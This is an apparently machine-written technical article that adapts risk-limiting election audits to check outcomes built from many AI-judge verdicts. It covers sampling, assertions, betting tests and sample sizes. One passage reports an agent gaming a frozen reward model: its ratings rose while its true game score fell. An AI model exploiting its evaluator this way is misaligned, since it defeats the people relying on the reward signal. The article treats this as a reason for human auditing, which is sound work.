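# Risk-limiting election audits as a template for bounding error in aggregated AI judgments

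## Election audits and aggregated AI judgments

A risk-limiting audit checks an election's vote count. After machines count the paper ballots and officials announce a winner, people draw ballots at random and read them by eye. They continue until the sample gives strong evidence that the announced winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. Several US states require these audits.

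Statisticians designed risk-limiting audits for elections, but the underlying problem is general. A machine makes many small readings, somebody combines them into one conclusion, and people have time to check only a few. Anyone who uses an AI system to grade thousands of answers faces much the same problem. Election auditors have worked out how many readings they must check and what they can conclude afterwards, which raises the question of how much of their method would work for AI judgments.

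### How officials audit a machine count

In November 2026, Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit of this kind, on the US Senate race. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that, by the state's figures, the Democrat James Talarico beat the Republican Ken Paxton by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. Talarico's win is the *reported outcome*, the conclusion that officials draw from all the votes together. The audit tests this conclusion but doesn't check the exact totals, which could be off by a few hundred votes without changing the winner.

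To draw ballots at random, officials need a *ballot manifest*, a complete list of the boxes or batches and the number of ballots in each, so that every ballot has an equal chance of selection. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, explain that an audit must not depend on the voting software being correct, so officials conventionally count the ballots in every batch by hand, without reading the votes. In their model of large states, this counting takes 95 to 99 percent of the audit's total time when the *margin*, the winner's lead as a share of all ballots, is moderate. The counts must also be accurate, because errors in the batch sizes about as large as the margin can void the audit's guarantee.

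Nobody should be able to predict or steer the draw. Texas started its selection by rolling 20 ten-sided dice, and the resulting number determined which ballots the counties had to pull from storage. The state had promised a livestream of the event in a press release that appears in The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026).

People then read those ballots. In a *polling audit*, they note only which candidate each sampled ballot favors and check whether the sample as a whole supports the reported winner. In a *comparison audit*, they compare each hand reading with the machine's record of that ballot, the *cast vote record*. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, comparing ballot by ballot typically needs the smallest sample, but the voting system has to export a separate record for every ballot, which older systems often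 cannot do.

The audit ends once the sample supports the reported outcome strongly enough. Until then, officials draw more ballots, a step known as *escalation*, and they may end up counting all of them, in which case the hand count decides who won. The support required depends on the *risk limit*, which is set in advance and is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong reported outcome.

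A random sample of a few hundred ballots can give strong evidence of who won an election, even a very large one, if the race isn't close. A 12-point lead in a two-way race gives the winner about 56 percent of the vote. If the race had really been a tie, a random sample of 400 ballots would show 56 percent or more for the reported winner less than once in 100 tries, and this holds almost equally well for a million ballots and for ten million. (Real audits need a more careful calculation, since officials may look at the evidence several times before they stop.) The National Academies' *Securing the Vote* puts the number of ballots to examine in an election with tens of millions at "as few as several hundred", though the number climbs steeply as the race gets closer. This arithmetic answers one of two demands made by the podcaster Joe Oltmann, whom Radcliffe quotes as saying of the Texas audit,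 "A dice roll is not an audit." He wanted a hand count of the whole race, which the arithmetic addresses, and publication of every chain-of-custody record, which it does not.

The demand for custody records is better founded. Stark (2020) states explicitly in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* that these audits check only the tabulation, and provide no guarantee about who truly won if the paper ballots are untrustworthy.

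### Where the method came from and who uses it

Hand checks of machine counts are older than risk-limiting audits. California has required them since 1965 in a random 1 percent of each county's precincts. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out in *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) that no flat percentage short of 100 gives high confidence in every contest, because the amount of error needed to change the winner differs between contests. In a race reported as 1,000 votes to 500, the machines could hide a tie by misreading 250 of the loser's ballots as votes for the winner. In a race reported as 760 to 740, ten misread ballots would be enough.

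Earlier statistical work showed how many precincts officials had to check to have a good chance of finding at least one error, if there was enough error to change the winner. But hand tallies routinely turn up small errors, and the earlier rules gave officials no way to decide whether to recount everything or check more precincts, or how many more to check.

Stark's method assumes that the reported outcome is wrong and requires the audit to produce evidence against that assumption. Officials draw some precincts at random and count them by hand. They then consider every way of distributing errors among the precincts that would have changed the winner, and compute the largest probability that any of these would produce a sample that looks as good as theirs. If this probability is small enough, they confirm the outcome. Otherwise they draw more precincts and repeat the calculation, until they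 either confirm the outcome or have counted everything. The procedure can therefore confirm a result from a sample, but only a full hand count can overturn one. Stark tried the calculation on two contests from November 2006, the US Senate race in Minnesota and a school board race in Sausalito, California. Later methods sample single ballots instead of the whole precincts used in the 2008 paper, and need to count far fewer ballots.

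The term "risk-limiting audit" came later, in 2009. By 2020, according to Stark, organizations including the American Statistical Association, the Presidential Commission on Election Administration and the League of Women Voters had recommended these audits. In 2018, the National Academies advised states to start with pilots and extend the audits to all federal and state contests within a decade.

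Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, four years after its first pilot. As of August 2026, MIT Election Lab counts seven states that require risk-limiting audits, six that have run pilots and three that let officials choose them. The Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026) lists the seven as Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas and Virginia, and adds that Connecticut will join them in 2027. Thirty-six states still require a traditional audit, which generally checks a fixed share of machines, precincts or ballots however close the race is. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) notes that there is no national standard.

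### AI verdicts and what people build from them

An AI judge is an AI system that evaluates something, often the output of another AI system. For example, a user might give it a question with two answers and ask which is better, or give it a computer program and ask whether the program does what the customer wanted. The AI's judgment on one such item is an *AI verdict*, and a qualified person's judgment on the same item is an *expert label*.

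A single verdict rarely decides much, and users combine many of them. A company choosing between two models can put the same 10,000 questions to both, let the judge pick the better answer each time, and buy the model with more wins. This is in effect a two-candidate election. The company could instead measure the share of one model's answers that the judge accepts, and use the model only if this pass rate is above 90 percent, which resembles a vote that needs a supermajority.

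Verdicts can also serve as a training signal, which is less like an election because they change an AI agent's behavior instead of deciding a winner. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by DeepMind researchers, describes an early version of the idea. A person gives feedback on what the agent does. A second system, the reward model, learns from this feedback to predict how the person would rate the agent's behavior. The reward model then repeatedly rates the agent on its own, and the agent learns to do whatever earns a high rating.

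Unchecked verdicts can do damage in this arrangement. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's ratings rose during training while its true game score fell sharply, because it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Such mistakes push the result in one direction, so adding more verdicts does not average them out.

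The same 2018 paper proposed *recursive reward modeling*, a way to judge work that people cannot easily judge unaided. People first train a simple agent with their own feedback. That agent then helps them evaluate a more capable one, which helps them evaluate the next, and so on. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading each novel from beginning to end to rate it would be far too slow for training. Instead, assistant agents summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and a person uses their reports to rate the novel. Each assistant's job is simpler than writing a novel, and people train the assistants by reward modeling too.

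The paper described a research direction without promising that it would work. It illustrates *recursive evaluation* more generally, in which an evaluator splits a hard judgment into smaller ones, makes these with AI help, and combines the answers level by level. The verdict on the whole novel is the *root*, and the smallest subtasks, such as checking the grammar of one chapter, are the *leaves*. Leike and colleagues warned that the split must cover every aspect of the work, because an agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. They left open whether mistakes at one level grow at the next.

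### Why people can check only a few verdicts

One obstacle to human checking is the number of judgments. Leike and colleagues observed that an agent could take weeks of real-time play to learn a single Atari game, which ruled out human feedback on every move. Another obstacle is the time each check takes. If an expert needs five minutes to compare two answers, checking 100,000 verdicts would take one person about four years of full-time work, while checking 400 would take less than a week. For some items, more time would not help, because the material is too technical or too large for an unaided person to judge. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, corporate networks, and actions with delayed effects, such as putting a new gene into an ecosystem. They expected the human share of the work to shrink with every level of recursion.

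A few hundred expert labels can give a useful estimate of how often the AI judge is right, but that estimate is not enough to establish whether the reported outcome is right. Suppose a judge compares two models on 10,000 questions and model A wins by 5,150 to 4,850. If the experts' verdicts would have split evenly, 150 verdicts wrongly given to A are enough to produce the reported lead. A judge that is right 98.5 percent of the time can therefore report a winner where there is none if all its errors favor the same model. A much less accurate judge may still pick the right model if the true lead is wide and the errors fall evenly on both sides. Stark's objection to the flat 1 percent audit applies here too, because the error has to be measured against the margin.

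### Counterparts

The table pairs the parts of an election audit with their likely counterparts in aggregated AI judgments. The pairing is an analogy, so what statisticians have proved about ballots applies to AI judgments only if the counterparts have the properties the proof relies on.

| Election | AI judgments |
|---|---|
| Ballot | Item, such as a question with two answers |
| Ballot manifest | Complete list of the items |
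| Machine reading (cast vote record) | AI verdict |
| Hand reading | Expert label |
| Reported winner | Reported outcome, such as "model A is better" |
| Full hand count | Full expert review |

Treating an AI verdict as the counterpart of a machine reading looks sound, at least where users store every verdict. Treating an expert label as the counterpart of a hand reading is more doubtful. Stark's 2008 paper could assume that "the truth is whatever the hand tally shows", but two qualified experts may disagree about which answer is better. Full expert review is also doubtful where people cannot judge the items without AI help. The reported outcome of a recursive evaluation is the verdict at its root, not a count.

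Reading a few hundred ballots by hand can limit the chance that the wrong candidate takes office. Can a small number of expert checks likewise limit the chance that a combined AI verdict is wrong?

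## What counts as the outcome, and what the risk limit promises

Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, argue that what matters is whether the voting machines worked well enough in this election to find the true winner. Some election officials instead describe their audits as a check that the machines work correctly, but Appel and Stark point out that machines never work perfectly. In Minnesota's 2008 US Senate race, the optical scanners matched the hand recount with 99.99 percent accuracy, which still left about 240 discrepancies among 2.4 million votes. That many discrepancies could change the winner if the lead were 400 votes, but not if it were 100,000.

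### The guarantee

For AI verdicts, a reported outcome such as "model A is better than model B on these 10,000 questions" is wrong if expert labels for the same 10,000 items would lead to a different conclusion. With a risk limit of α, a risk-limiting audit offers this guarantee:

- If the reported outcome is wrong, the audit fails to correct it with probability at most α.
- If the reported outcome is right, the audit never changes it.

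Only a full expert review can overturn an outcome, and it would confirm one that was right. A wrong outcome stands only if the sample happens to look convincing enough to stop the audit before a full review. Auditors choose their stopping rule so that the chance of this is at most α.

The probability in this guarantee comes entirely from the random draw of items, and the errors can follow any pattern. Lindeman and Stark (2012) stress that the limit holds no matter why the outcome is wrong, including because of configuration errors, bugs, or deliberate fraud. In an audit of AI verdicts, the limit would likewise hold if the judge overrated long answers, a script swapped the two models' names in some files, or a developer altered verdicts by hand, provided that nobody could predict which items the auditors would draw.

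A common alternative is to ask several AI judges and trust the majority, which works best if the judges make their mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs of judges' errors in a bank of ten. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, one system was significantly better only when the analysis ignored shared errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on the same 38 items of one language task. If their errors were independent, even one such item would be unlikely. The items may just be hard, so this does not prove that the judges share a flaw. An audit works in either case because it compares the outcome with expert labels and does not rely on the judges' errors canceling out.

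The guarantee alone does not make an audit useful. Suppose an auditor rolls a 20-sided die, accepts the reported outcome if it shows 20, and otherwise has experts label every item. This accepts a wrong outcome one time in 20, so it is a valid risk-limiting audit with a 5 percent risk limit. But it is very expensive, because experts must label every item 19 times in 20, even when the reported outcome is correct. Practical audits get the same guarantee from evidence against the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the reported winner did not really win.

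The risk limit has to hold for narrow errors as well as large ones. According to *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020), the risk in a two-candidate race is typically highest when the truth is an exact tie. In the earlier example, the chance that at least 56 percent of 400 sampled ballots favor the reported winner is less than 1 in 100 if the race is tied, but less than 1 in 100,000 if the reported winner really trails by 45 percent to 55. An audit strict enough for ties therefore catches larger errors far more often than its risk limit requires.

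### What the risk limit does not measure

A 5 percent risk limit means that if a reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a 5 percent chance of confirming it. The chance that a confirmed outcome is wrong is a different figure, because it also depends on how often reported outcomes are wrong before the audit. Lindeman and Stark warn against a mistake similar to confusing the two. Suppose a company audits 1,000 comparisons between models at a 5 percent risk limit, and 100 of the reported winners are wrong. On average, at most 5 of these survive. If samples confirm all 900 right outcomes, up to about 5 of 905 confirmed outcomes are wrong, or 0.6 percent. Now suppose the judge gets 900 of the 1,000 winners wrong and the risk limit stays the same. If samples confirm all 100 right outcomes, up to 45 wrong ones survive alongside them on average, so as many as 31 percent of the outcomes confirmed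 from a sample are wrong.

To calculate the probability that a particular outcome is wrong, auditors need a starting assumption about how likely that was before the audit. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) describes audits in which the auditor starts with such a prior belief, updates it as ballots are sampled, and stops when the computed probability of a wrong outcome falls below a threshold such as 5 percent. Rivest calls this threshold a *Bayesian risk limit* to distinguish it from the ordinary risk limit, and considers both approaches useful. The ordinary risk limit needs no prior belief, which is an advantage when readers do not trust each other's assumptions.

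The risk limit is also not an error rate for single items or a margin of error for the totals. An audit can properly confirm a win even if the judge was wrong about a third of the items. After an audit confirms a reported win of 5,600 to 4,400, A's true share could still be 52 or 60 percent.

The outcome also covers only the listed items. Model A can truly win on these 10,000 questions and lose on the next 10,000, and developers can make this more likely by choosing among many versions of a model. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite Meta, which tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform for head-to-head comparisons and released the best. With that many tries, the top variant probably owes part of its score to luck with the particular questions. An audit would not catch this, because experts would correctly mark the lucky answers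 as good.

### How a judge with 90 percent agreement can pick the wrong model

Suppose an AI judge compares models A and B on 10,000 questions and prefers A's answer on 5,600 and B's on 4,400. The judge agrees with experts 90 percent of the time, so 1,000 verdicts are wrong. Whether A really won depends on how many of those wrong verdicts favored A.

| Verdicts wrongly given to A | Verdicts wrongly given to B | Result by expert labels (A to B) |
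|---|---|---|
| 425 | 575 | 5,750 to 4,250 |
| 500 | 500 | 5,600 to 4,400 |
| 800 | 200 | 5,000 to 5,000 |
| 900 | 100 | 4,800 to 5,200 |

A judge that is right 90 percent of the time whichever answer is better would produce the errors in the top row and understate A's lead. But if the judge overrates long answers and A writes longer ones, most errors will favor A, and the reported winner may be wrong.

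Each verdict wrongly given to A adds two to A's lead, because it takes a win from B and gives it to A. Each verdict wrongly given to B subtracts two. A therefore really won if and only if

(verdicts wrongly given to A) − (verdicts wrongly given to B) < 600,

which is half the reported lead of 1,200. Agreement with experts settles the question by itself only if the total number of errors is below 600, which means agreement above 94 percent.

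A result of 8,000 to 2,000 needs much less agreement than the closer one, for which 90 percent is not enough. At 75 percent agreement there are 2,500 errors, and even if every one of them favored A, the experts would still prefer A by 5,500 to 4,500.

### Evidence that overall accuracy can mislead

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured this effect in a real evaluation. Six AI models answered questions about 180 invented cities, films and scientists. Some follow-up prompts neutrally asked the model to reconsider its answer, while others pressed it to commit. An automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims about the invented subject. In a balanced check of 288 answers, the scorer agreed with the reference labels 92 percent of the time, and its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.916. Yet its false-alarm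 rate ranged from 2.6 percent with one type of prompt to 33.3 percent with another.

Such differences distort comparisons between prompts. A prompt's net error is the share of its answers that are false alarms minus the share that are missed cases, and the reported difference between two prompts is off by exactly the difference between their net errors. On 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over the neutral prompt, by the automatic scorer's labels. By the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, and the data were compatible with no increase.

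The study supports a modest conclusion. None of the three comparisons Crayton checked on matched cases changed direction, and the variation in false-alarm rates was not statistically significant. The reference labels came from another AI model, so nobody knows how closely they match human judgment.

AI judges can also agree poorly with humans on single items and still produce a nearly correct outcome. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five AI judges gave verdicts on 4,000 head-to-head battles, which the study used to rank nine systems. Their median agreement with human voters was only 0.217, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the reported rank correlations imply that two of the judges put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes did. Two others matched on 30 pairs and the fifth on only 21, so the median agreement was a poor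 guide to the quality of each ranking.

Agreement also depends on which people the judge is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Auditing the outcome does not solve this problem, since a different panel might pick a different winner. Auditors have to state whose labels count before they draw any items, much as Lindeman and Stark require officials to fix the rules for reading ballots before an audit starts.

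Measuring a judge's accuracy still helps users decide whether the judge is worth running. One measurement can also serve many later evaluations if their items are similar, whereas auditors must repeat an audit for every outcome. But an accuracy measurement cannot establish whether a particular outcome is correct unless the margin is wide enough.

### Turning an outcome into assertions

Auditors must express an outcome in numbers before they can test it. Stark showed in the 2020 SHANGRLA paper that the same numerical form works for many voting rules. An *assertion* states that the average of a list of bounded numbers is above one half, and an *assorter* is the rule that assigns a number to each ballot or item. Auditors choose a set of assertions that, if all true, imply that the reported outcome is right. Three of Stark's assorters translate directly into common AI evaluations.

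| Reported outcome | Number for each item |
|---|---|
| Model A beats model B | 1 if A's answer is better, 0 if B's is better, ½ for a draw |
| A model's pass rate is above f | 1/(2f) if the answer passes, 0 if it fails, ½ if it has no valid label |
| A's rubric total is higher than B's | (a − b + s)/(2s), where a and b are the two models' points on the item and s is the maximum |

For "A beats B", the average is above one half exactly when A has more wins than B. The rule is the rubric formula with s = 1, one point for the better answer and none for the other.

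The pass-rate rule comes from elections that require a supermajority. Suppose a company will use a model only if more than 90 percent of its answers pass. Each pass counts as 1/1.8 and each failure as 0. If exactly 90 percent pass, the average is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, so the average is above one half only if the pass rate is above 90 percent. To check that fewer than 1 percent of answers are harmful, auditors can count harmless answers as passes and set the threshold f to 0.99. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) also allows thresholds below one half, which would suit a claim such as "the model solves more than 30 percent of these problems".

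Suppose a rubric allows up to 10 points per item. If A scores 8 and B scores 6 on an item, the item gets (8 − 6 + 10)/20 = 0.6. If A scores 2 and B scores 9, it gets 0.15. The average over all items is above one half exactly when A's total is higher than B's.

The assertion is about the expert labels, which determine the true outcome. Auditors can also apply the assorter to the AI verdicts to get the reported average. The *margin*, v, is twice the reported average minus one. In the running example the reported average is 0.56, so v = 0.12, which is A's lead of 1,200 as a share of the 10,000 items. The margin would be the same if A had 5,000 wins and B 3,800, with 1,200 draws. A reported pass rate of 93 percent against a required 90 percent gives a margin of 0.033, and average rubric scores of 7.4 and 7.1 out of 10 give 0.03.

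Blom, Budurushi and colleagues (2021), in *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections*, give a general recipe for outcomes that depend on weighted totals. First, write the condition so that some weighted sum must be above zero, and call each item's contribution to the sum g. Then find the lowest value that g can take, and call it −m. The assorter is

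(g + m)/(2m),

which is never negative and has an average above one half exactly when the sum is above zero. For the pass rate, the condition is that the number of passes minus f times the number of valid labels is above zero. A pass contributes 1 − f and a failure contributes −f, so m = f, and the recipe returns the values 1/(2f) and 0 from the table. The same recipe covers a company that counts coding questions three times as heavily as writing questions.

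The recipe starts from a known condition, and Blom and colleagues suspect that no general method exists for finding assertions that guarantee an outcome. Their framework also handles only outcomes that follow when all the assertions are true. A rule like "approve the model if it beats the old one on coding or on writing" therefore doesn't fit directly, but auditors could commit in advance to testing the coding claim, which is enough for approval if true.

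### Why many assertions need no correction

To show that one of nine models won, auditors need eight assertions, one against each rival. Researchers who run many statistical tests usually have to make each test stricter, because every additional test is another chance of a false positive. Stark proved that these audits need no such correction. Suppose the reported outcome is wrong. Then at least one assertion, F, is false, and

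P(audit confirms every assertion) ≤ P(audit confirms F) ≤ α.

The proof works because the audit stops only when it has confirmed every assertion, so extra assertions can only make a wrong outcome harder to confirm. The proof does not apply when auditors check outcomes separately and publish each one as soon as a sample confirms it. If 20 reported winners were all wrong and the auditors drew a separate sample for each at a 5 percent risk limit, the chance of confirming at least one could be as high as 64 percent.

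Extra assertions can still make an audit longer, because the assertion with the smallest margin usually determines how many items the auditors must check. In *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections*, Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2023) used ballots from New South Wales to estimate how many ballots auditors would need to check if the winner had to beat every rival head to head. At a 5 percent risk limit, they estimated 15 ballots for the 2015 contest in Manly and 4,689 for the one in Lismore, where the winner led one rival by 186 votes.

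### Ties, rankings, ratings and unbounded scores

If experts would split 5,000 to 5,000, the average for "A beats B" is exactly one half and the assertion is false. A reported win that is actually a tie therefore counts as a wrong outcome. A reported tie is harder to audit because no partial sample can show that two totals are exactly equal, and Blom and colleagues require a full hand count when certain ties affect who wins. Exact equality between AI models is seldom interesting, so a user could instead report that the two models are within 2 percentage points of each other. This requires two assertions, that A's lead is above −2 percent of the items and that it is below 2 percent.

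A full ranking is harder to confirm than a winner. If nine models are ranked by total points, auditors need to check only eight assertions, one for each pair of neighbors, because these settle the order of all the other pairs. If the ranking rests on head-to-head wins, they need to check all 36 pairs, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Neighbors in a ranking also tend to have close scores. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbors on a public leaderboard and found that in 391 of them, the difference could easily be due to the choice of questions. Their test didn't cover grading errors, but a few of those could also reverse leads that small. An audit of the whole ranking would probably end in full expert review, while an audit of first place might not.

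Some rules for choosing a winner from head-to-head results fit the framework badly. Under the Copeland rule, the candidate who beats the most rivals wins. Blom and colleagues explain that this rule does not translate directly into assertions because it counts the results of comparisons instead of adding up ballots. Auditors could confirm every pairwise result and derive the winner from those, but a single near-tie between two weak models could then force a full review. The Kemeny–Young rule, which selects the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences, can be translated into assertions, but it needs more than 400 million of them for 13 candidates.

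Many AI leaderboards rank models by *Bradley–Terry ratings*, which estimate each model's strength. The method assumes that a model of strength s beats one of strength t with probability s/(s + t), and finds the strengths that best fit all the results. A rating is not a sum over items, so "A has the highest rating" is generally not an assertion about an average. But when every pair of models meets equally often, the ratings put the models in order of total wins, which auditors can check with the usual assertions. This is because the best-fitting strengths make each model's expected number of wins equal to its actual number, and a stronger model always has more expected wins when all pairs meet equally often.

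Auditors cannot solve the problem by checking head-to-head results instead. Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that a model that beats every other model need not have the highest rating. Suppose three models meet 100 times per pair. A beats B and C by 51 to 49 each, and B beats C by 90 to 10. B gets the highest rating because it has 139 wins to A's 102, although A beats both rivals. Since ratings and head-to-head results can produce different winners, auditors have to check whichever outcome the leaderboard published.

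Bayesian audits avoid this difficulty. In Rivest's method, the auditor uses the sample to generate many plausible versions of the unseen votes, applies the outcome rule to each, and checks how often the reported winner loses. This works with any rule, including Bradley–Terry, but it provides a Bayesian risk limit rather than the worst-case guarantee.

Scores without an upper bound are a more basic obstacle. Stark notes that without a limit on the error in a single ballot, one extreme value could make the outcome wrong, and only a prohibitively large sample could rule this out. Suppose an evaluation adds up AI agents' profits over 10,000 simulated business tasks and reports that agent A is $50,000 ahead. A single misrecorded task could account for the whole lead, and a random sample of 400 tasks would miss it 96 percent of the time. For each task, the organizers could cap the profit that counts,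 or count only which agent earned more. Either choice changes the outcome the evaluation reports, so they should make it before publishing the result. A very high cap helps little, because the margin for a score contest is the average lead per item divided by the maximum score. An average lead of 0.3 points gives a margin of 0.03 when the maximum is 10, but only 0.0003 when it is 1,000.

### Evaluations with no single outcome

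One objection to the whole approach is that many AI evaluations have no winner. Developers may want a profile of strengths and weaknesses, and different models may suit different users best. Khalaf and colleagues divided votes from the leaderboard LMArena into four groups by prompt language. Their starting method selected a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the pooled votes. When they looked for the choice with the best result in its worst language group, they got a mixture of four models. An audit that confirms the pooled winner would be of little use to someone whose language group prefers another model.

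The best reply is that an evaluation with no outcome of its own gains one when a decision depends on its result. If a company will deploy a model only if its pass rate is above 90 percent, the assertion is that the pass rate is above 90 percent. A company that serves users in four languages can require the model to meet that threshold in each, which takes four assertions and, by the argument above, no correction.

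Readers may need different thresholds, so auditors can test all possible thresholds on the same sample and report the highest one they can confirm, say 91 percent. Evidence that the pass rate is above 91 percent is also evidence that it is above any lower figure. The reported figure is too high only if the audit wrongly rejects the hypothesis that the pass rate is no higher than its true value, which happens with probability at most α. Statisticians call such a figure a lower confidence bound. Buyers who need 85 percent and buyers who need 90 can both rely on it, even if they choose their thresholds after seeing it.

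The reply does not cover verdicts used as a training signal, because there is no reported outcome to confirm until training ends and someone has to decide whether the agent is good enough to use.

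## Confirming an outcome from expert labels alone

A polling audit needs only the reported winner and expert labels for randomly drawn items. In the earlier example, model A beat model B by 5,600 to 4,400 on 10,000 questions, according to an AI judge. Experts label randomly drawn questions one at a time, and after each label the auditors decide whether they have enough evidence to stop.

Because of these repeated decisions, auditors can't use an ordinary statistical test. A test with a 5 percent error rate keeps to that rate if the auditors look at the result once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. If they look after every label and stop at the first favorable result, then when the true result is a tie, they will wrongly confirm the outcome far more than 5 percent of the time. Auditors therefore use an *anytime-valid test*, whose error guarantee holds however often they look and whenever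 they stop. The usual way to build one is to treat the audit as a series of bets.

### Betting that A won

Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets at even odds that each new label will favor A. These bets are fair if experts would split evenly between the models, and worse than fair if A really lost. The gambler can expect to make money only if A really won, so a large gain is evidence that A did.

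*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) sets the size of each bet from the reported result. Since A's reported share is 56 percent, the gambler bets 12 percent of the current stake each time. A label for A multiplies the stake by 2 × 0.56 = 1.12, and a label for B multiplies it by 2 × 0.44 = 0.88. If the first four labels are A, A, B and A, the stake goes from 1 to 1.12, 1.25, 1.10 and 1.24. The auditors confirm the outcome when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5 percent risk limit.

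The stake is also how many times more probable the observed labels would be if A's share were 56 percent than if the models were tied. Abraham Wald studied tests of this form in the 1940s. As Stark explains, Wald proved that no other sequentially valid test needs a smaller sample on average if the true share is exactly the assumed one.

### Why auditors can stop at any moment

The threshold of 20 comes from *Ville's inequality*. Suppose a quantity T starts at 1, never becomes negative, and at each step has an expected next value no higher than its present value. Then

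P(T ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose many gamblers bet on a tied contest, each starting with 1 and quitting on reaching 20. No bet has a positive expected gain, so on average they finish with at most 1. If more than 5 percent of them reached 20, their money alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible.

The inequality limits the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20, so the auditors can check it as often as they like and order more labels after a disappointing result. The only condition is that they fix the size of each bet before they see its label.

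This freedom can mean that an audit needs more labels. If 224 of the first 400 labels (56 percent) favor A, the stake is 17.9 and the audit has to continue. In a tied contest, the chance of ever reaching 17.9 could be as high as 1/17.9, or 5.6 percent. By the earlier calculation for 400 ballots, auditors who had planned a single look could have stopped with this result.

### How many labels an audit needs

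Because the stake grows by multiplication, its growth is easiest to follow in logarithms. If A's true share is 56 percent, each label adds on average

0.56 × ln 1.12 + 0.44 × ln 0.88 ≈ 0.0072

to the logarithm of the stake. The audit ends when this logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, so it needs roughly 3.0/0.0072, or a little over 400 labels.

For a margin v, the multipliers are 1 + v and 1 − v, and the average gain per label is close to v²/2. Dividing ln(1/α) by this gives the approximate sample size:

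n ≈ 2 ln(1/α)/v².

A 12 percent margin needs about 416 labels, and a 2 percent margin about 15,000. The margin enters as a square because halving it halves both the size of the gambler's bets and how favorable each bet is, so the audit needs four times as many labels. The risk limit matters much less. Tightening it from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the number of labels for a 12 percent margin from about 416 to 640.

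The formula agrees well with simulations. For a 60–40 result and a 10 percent risk limit, *ClipAudit* (Rivest, 2017) calculates 115 ballots from the formula and cites a simulated average of 119. Most elections are not very close, so the samples are often small. Lindeman and colleagues computed the expected sample for 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008 and found a median of 307 ballots.

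These are averages, and single audits vary a lot, so auditors who have to order all their labels at once should order more than the average. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a sample of average size is enough only a little more than half the time. For about a 90 percent chance of finishing in one round, it suggests two to four times as many, or roughly 830 to 1,660 labels in the example.

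### Drawing from a finite list

A sample of 15,000 labels makes no sense for a list of 10,000 questions. The formula assumes auditors put each question back after drawing it, so they may draw it again. If they set drawn questions aside instead, they also learn something about the remaining questions from each label.

Suppose the first 500 labels favor A by 300 to 200. If the whole list were tied at 5,000 each, the remaining 9,500 questions would contain 4,700 wins for A, and the next label would favor A with probability 49.5 percent. A fair bet on A should therefore pay slightly more than even odds. In general, if the labels so far add up to S (1 for each A, 0 for each B, ½ for each draw), the average of the remaining items under a tie is

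μ = (N/2 − S)/(N − j + 1)

just before draw j from a list of N. When S passes N/2, a tie is no longer possible and A has certainly won. If A really won, the audit is therefore sure to confirm it at some point, at the latest when the experts have labeled everything.

Samples drawn this way also vary less, which reduces the number of labels. If n₀ is the sample size from the formula above, a rough correction is

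n ≈ n₀/(1 + n₀/N).

The table applies it to a list of 10,000 questions at a 5 percent risk limit, with five minutes of expert time per label.

| Margin | Labels, very large list | Labels, list of 10,000 | Expert hours, list of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 148 | 12 |
| 12% | 416 | 399 | 33 |
| 5% | 2,397 | 1,933 | 161 |
| 2% | 14,979 | 5,997 | 500 |
| 1% | 59,915 | 8,570 | 714 |

The correction somewhat overestimates the sample size for narrow margins. With 20,000 ballots and a 2 percent margin, it gives a sample of about 8,600, while Stark's simulations averaged 7,702. The correction hardly matters for wide margins. *A Unified Evaluation*, the comparison of polling methods cited earlier, found only small differences between the two ways of drawing unless auditors sample about a fifth of the ballots.

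### When the reported share is too high

BRAVO performs best when the reported share is correct, and it can fail badly when the share is too high, even if the reported winner really won. Suppose the judge wrongly gave 700 questions to A and 300 to B. A's true share is then 52 percent instead of 56. The reported outcome is right, but the average gain per label becomes

0.52 × ln 1.12 + 0.48 × ln 0.88 ≈ −0.0024.

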